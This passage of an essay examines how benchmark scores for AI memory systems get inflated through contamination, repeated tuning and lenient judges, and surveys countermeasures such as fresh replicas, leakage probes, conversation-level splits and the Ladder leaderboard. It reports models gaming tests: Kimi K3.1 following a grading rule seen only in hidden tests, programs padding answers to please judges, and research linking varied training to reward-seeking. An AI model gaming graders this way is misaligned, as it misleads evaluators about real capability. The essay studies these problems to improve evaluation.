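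A lower score on a replica means little if the replica is harder, so the team also compared the difficulty of the two tests. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8k problems. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both tests.

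Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Drops tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's questions, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Many of the lesser-known models the team tested from near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse on GSM1k, which the team describes as evidence of Goodhart's law.

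A replica of LongMemEval would need 500 new histories, and it could still miss a modest amount of inflation. At 80% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the difference between the old and new scores has a standard error of

√(1.8² + 1.8²) = 2.5 points.

Choosing among fifty versions would be expected to raise the score by only two to four points through luck. Zhang and colleagues could be more confident because they saw the same pattern across whole families of models. For memory systems, it would help to run a plain, untuned search on both the old and new questions, since a lower score on the new ones would suggest that they are harder.

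### Reworded questions and altered facts

Rewording the existing questions takes less work than writing a new test, and a model that has memorised the original text may do worse on the reworded questions. But the conversations stay the same, so a version of the assistant that happened to suit them keeps most of its advantage. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, also warn that rewording tends to make a benchmark less useful and change its difficulty.

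Changing the facts is a stronger test of memorisation. If a LoCoMo conversation mentioned a greyhound called Biscuit, a tester could rename the dog in both the conversation and the reference answer. A system that still answered "Biscuit" would be recalling its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a similar case in coding. The model Kimi K3.1 followed a grading rule that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests, and kept following the rule after researchers edited the task to contradict it.

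A lower score on altered tasks is harder to interpret. The same study tested two models on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The study suggests that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks, but the modified tasks could also be more difficult. Human solve rates like those for GSM1k would help distinguish these explanations.

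### Scores with no memory and with the whole history

In *M★*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a coding model write a memory system as a program and improve it over 20 rounds. As a control, they had GPT-5.4 Mini answer 100 LoCoMo questions without memory. The judge accepted three of its answers, compared with 61 from the best program, so guessing and general knowledge explain very little of the program's score. With only 100 questions, the true no-memory rate could still be as high as 8%. But on ALFWorld, a test of household tasks, the model completed 74% of the tasks in unfamiliar settings without memory and 88% with the improved program, so most of that score has nothing to do with memory.

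The control has to be repeated for each answering model. Without memory, the word overlap with LoCoMo's reference answers was 0.036 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.016 for GPT-5-mini and 0.115 for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek may have seen some of LoCoMo in training, or its guesses may just share more words with the references. The control also misses anything a model might recall only after reading a retrieved passage from a familiar conversation, because an empty memory store supplies no passages.

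The full-context baseline is most informative when it uses the same answering prompt as the tuned system. Suppose a developer adds an instruction about date formats and the score rises from 80% to 84%. If the same instruction raises the full-context baseline from 70% to 74%, the gain probably came from the prompt rather than from a better memory system.

### Checking for gains from a lenient judge

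penfieldlabs' test, in which LoCoMo's usual judge accepted nearly 63% of vague wrong answers, measured how much a developer could gain from the judge. To find out whether a particular system has gained, people would have to re-mark a sample of its answers from before and after tuning. If the judge's mistakes in the system's favour became more common, some of the improvement came from the judge.

Pan and colleagues report signs of this in their own results. They also evolved programs for medical, legal and financial questions, and acknowledge that the judges on those tests tend to give long answers higher scores. The evolved programs include instructions for the agent to write long, detailed answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the same answers, the programs still beat the strongest baseline on all four tests. Their lead fell from 9.2 points to 4.3 on legal questions but grew on both medical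 tests. The first judge's biases therefore can't explain the whole advantage, although a second judge that also favours long answers would not reveal scores inflated by length.

### Signs that a model has seen the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checks for contamination by giving a model a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after it has answered. The researchers tested base models, which have not yet been trained to chat and tend to continue any text in the same format. If a model goes on to write out other questions from the same test set word for word, with their answers, it has almost certainly trained on them.

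Leakage varied widely among the four base models. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 80% of GSM8k, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and under 1%. The study then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last.

The Anti-Hack score is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8k, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so it must have solved

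17.2 / 19.9 = 86%

of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. The leak may therefore have added only a few points. It could also have added more, since the probe can miss questions that the model saw in training but didn't recite. Only a fresh set such as GSM1k could settle this.

The 20 benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and code. None tests memory, so the study provides no evidence about LoCoMo or LongMemEval. Anyone could run the same probe on LoCoMo with an open base model. It would be harder with the commercial models that many memory systems use, because their base versions are not public.

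For models trained to act as agents, the researchers checked whether the output contained rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. Such rules appeared while Kimi K3.1 Pro was solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. One Kimi K3.1 Pro output listed the exact vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a piece of choral music. Textbooks give standard ranges, so this match could come from ordinary knowledge, but ordinary knowledge doesn't easily explain the increase from one task to nine. A memory researcher could run a similar check by asking a model with an empty memory store about LoCoMo's invented friends.

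### Why to split by conversation

A developer who wants a final score that isn't inflated has to set some data aside before tuning begins. With LoCoMo, this should be whole conversations rather than individual questions. Suppose a system keeps confusing a speaker's two sisters, and the developer fixes this with a rule about their nicknames. If half of the questions about that speaker are in the test set, the rule also raises the test score, even though it doesn't help a new user with different relatives. LongMemEval has less of this problem because each question comes with its own history.

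*ERSkill* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to choose which kind of search to use for each question. The paper splits LoCoMo correctly, by assigning all the questions about a conversation to the same part of the data. It uses 699 of the usual 1,540 questions: 233 for training, 152 for validation and 314 for the final test.

The paper doesn't give the number of conversations in its final test, but it is probably only two, because Yu and colleagues counted 314 questions in LoCoMo's last two conversations. If the within-conversation correlation is 0.02, the illustrative value used earlier, 314 questions from two conversations are about as informative as 76 independent ones, and a score of 73% has a standard error of about five points. *ERSkill* led the best baseline by 13 points with GPT-5.4-nano. Some of the error cancels in that comparison because both systems were tested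 on the same conversations, but two conversations are very few to generalise from.

Pan and colleagues split LoCoMo by question, using 1,440 questions for tuning and 100 for the final test, with all 272 sessions available as history. They don't say whether the two sets of questions share conversations, but the sets almost certainly do, since the ten conversations average 154 questions each and only 100 questions were held back. The final score therefore applies to new questions about conversations already used in tuning, and may overstate how well the program would do with new people.

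The effect could be small, because the search scored its programs on a fixed set of at most 60 questions and the coding model saw only two failed answers per round, so it never worked through most of the 1,440. The team also checked the programs for text copied from the benchmarks. One LoCoMo candidate contained 81 copied strings, but the final program had none. The best program for legal questions had 89. Other developers could run this check on their prompts with little effort, although it would not find a general rule such as "write dates in full".

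The program also did better than plain search on LongMemEval, with a word overlap of 0.37 compared with 0.28, but this comparison used only 20 questions. The main LoCoMo result seems to have benefited from some luck. The program scored a word overlap of 0.459, against 0.373 for Mem0, but five runs of the whole search averaged 0.421, and one scored below Mem0. Tuning on seven conversations and testing on the other three would show how much of the lead remains with new speakers.

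### The Ladder

If a developer sees the score on a held-out set, changes something and tests again, that set has become part of the tuning data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that gives away less with each test. The organiser keeps the answers secret, chooses a step size η, and does the following for each submission:

1. Calculate its score on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the displayed best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best.
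3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

Here is an example with a step size of two points:

| Submission | Actual score (hidden) | Score it must exceed | Score the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | – | 80% |
| 2 | 81.4% | 82% | 80% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 82% | 82% |
| 4 | 83.6% | 84% | 82% |

The developer doesn't learn that the fourth submission scored 0.8 points more than the third, so they can't build on a difference that may be luck.

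Blum and Hardt prove that this works even against a developer who chooses each submission as cunningly as possible. With k submissions, n test questions and a suitable step size, the displayed score is, with high probability, within about

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true accuracy of the best submission so far, up to a constant factor. The proof counts the sequences of feedback a developer could receive. Since the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, there are relatively few such sequences, and the developer's choices can't depend on anything else about the hidden answers.

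A leaderboard that shows every score can be wrong by an amount that grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. In one demonstration, an attacker submitted random guesses to a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, kept the guesses that scored above 50%, and combined them by majority vote. The combined submission scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but would get only about half of any other questions right. The same kind of attack inflated the score only slightly under the Ladder, which shows a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

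The mathematical guarantee is useless for a test as small as LongMemEval, because by the paper's inequality, guaranteeing an error below five points after 50 submissions would take about 260,000 questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the error rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness, but no method can do better than about √(log k / n), where n is the number of questions and k the number of submissions. These are worst cases, and real developers rarely behave like the attacker. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking barely changed, which suggests that the rule does little harm to honest competitors.

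The Ladder also has a version with no step size to choose. It displays a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If two versions of a memory system disagree on 8% of LongMemEval's 500 questions, as in the earlier example with correlated errors, that threshold is

√(0.08 / 500) = 0.013, or 1.3 points.

A vendor could apply this rule in-house by having a script hide smaller changes from the people doing the tuning.

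The Ladder protects a test less well when many companies share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so twenty vendors would need about twenty times as many questions as one. The Ladder also doesn't prevent gains that are specific to the test. For example, a prompt that satisfies the judge on a whole class of questions may add five points to a score, and the leaderboard will show the higher score.

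Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method, the reusable holdout, in 2015. A program compares each version's score on the developer's tuning set with its score on a hidden set. If the two are close, the program reports the tuning score, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. A developer whose system scored 86% on the tuning set and 85% on the hidden set would see 86%, but one whose system scored 86% and 79% would see a number near 79%. Each report of a hidden-set score uses up part of a fixed budget, and once the budget is gone, the hidden set needs replacing.

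### Hidden test sets and their costs

Both methods require hidden answers, but LoCoMo and LongMemEval are entirely public. A hidden benchmark would also stop developers from reading the questions their system failed and writing a patch for each, as MemPalace's developers did.

The main drawback of a hidden test is that outsiders can't check it. penfieldlabs was able to find 99 faulty answers in LoCoMo because anyone can download it, and the same errors in a hidden benchmark might have gone unnoticed for years. Al-Lawati and colleagues similarly object that private tests run by a trusted third party make independent verification harder. Someone also has to take on that role, and Meta's private MemoryBench has no such third party.

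Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. To test commercial models, they had to send the questions to the companies that ran those models. They thought it unlikely that the companies would train on the questions, but held back a few finished problems in case the rest leaked.

This kind of leak is harder to avoid in memory testing, because memory products are designed to store what they receive. When a benchmark's organiser tests a hosted product, the vendor's servers receive every conversation and question, though not the reference answers. The organiser could avoid the problem by running the software on their own machines, if the vendor allows it, or by using new conversations for each test.

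Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. They would withhold the text of each question, release the internal state of a model that has read it, and translate that state for use in other models. This would not suit most memory systems, which need a conversation as text to extract facts from it and search it.

### New questions in every round

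Developers can also stop reuse from inflating scores by regenerating the test. They can choose a version of their system using one set of questions and report its score on the next, so that neither lucky selection nor memorised answers raise the reported score. AMemGym and EMemBench already make this possible, and AMemGym can create and simulate a new user for less than a dollar. Each round should use new people, histories and answers, but keep the same mix of question types, history length and judge so that scores from different rounds are comparable.

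Some rounds will still be harder than others by accident, so the organiser should run the same reference system every time. Suppose a memory system scores 84% in March and 80% in September, while the reference system, a plain search with a fixed open model, scores 70% and then 62%. The September questions were probably harder, because the reference system's score also fell, and the memory system's lead over it grew from 14 points to 18. The reference system needs an open model because companies withdraw commercial ones. The organiser could also reuse a few secret questions in every round, as some school examinations do, although these will eventually leak.

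Systems can be tuned to a test generator that never changes, just as they can to a fixed test. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, list predictable generators and repeated feedback among the shortcuts that can replace the ability a test is meant to measure. AMemGym can create new users, but they all reveal the tracked details in their first message, and EMemBench reuses the same question templates. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that arithmetic tests that fill a template with new numbers cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. New conversations from the same generator therefore won't reveal a test-specific gain. To detect one, the organiser has to change the question types, the simulated user's habits or the judge from time to time, and rerun old systems so that the scores can still be compared.

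### Rounds of hard examples

Some benchmarks go further and base each round on what current models get wrong. *Dynabench* (2021) is a platform where people write examples that a model fails, and developers can train the next model on them. The test was meant to keep changing so that it would not saturate as fixed tests do.

In theory, this process improves the model at first but can stall after only three rounds. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) prove this in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* for a cycle that alternates between collecting data and training the model. A design in which the rounds depend on each other in a hierarchy guarantees strictly more progress but is considerably more complex to run. Simulations on two popular datasets supported both results.

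Under the theorem, progress can stall after three rounds but does not have to. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) collected 20 rounds of examples and stopped because performance was levelling off. People found the model harder to fool as it was updated.

Both results concern how much a model learns from the new examples. They would apply to a memory benchmark if its organisers kept adding questions that the best system failed and developers trained on those questions. They don't apply to a test that is regenerated only to measure progress. Such a test is unfair to a system if its questions were chosen because that system failed them. If an organiser collects 500 questions that Mem0 gets wrong, Mem0 will come last on them even if it is the best system overall. Choosing questions that several systems fail would reduce this bias.

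### Training on many different tests

Developers who train a memory system by reinforcement learning could also train it on ten benchmarks instead of one, so that a quirk of LoCoMo's judge would affect only a tenth of the training. But the mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) implies that more varied training, with the same total amount of computing, can favour strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

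For a memory system, such a strategy might be to guess whenever it finds no relevant memory. If none of the ten tests had unanswerable questions, they would all reinforce guessing. Varied training would then reduce the gains specific to each test but strengthen any habit that all the tests reward. This is a reason to vary how the tests reward answers as well as their topics, for example by including unanswerable questions and cases where the assistant should not mention a true memory.

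The prediction is about reinforcement learning in general, so applying it to memory systems is an extrapolation. If it does hold for them, a system trained on ten benchmarks could do well on an eleventh partly because it has learned how such tests are graded. A good score on a new benchmark would then be weaker evidence of better memory for that system than for one trained on LoCoMo alone. The prediction has little bearing on developers who edit prompts by hand, and it is not a reason to avoid using varied tests to measure a finished system.
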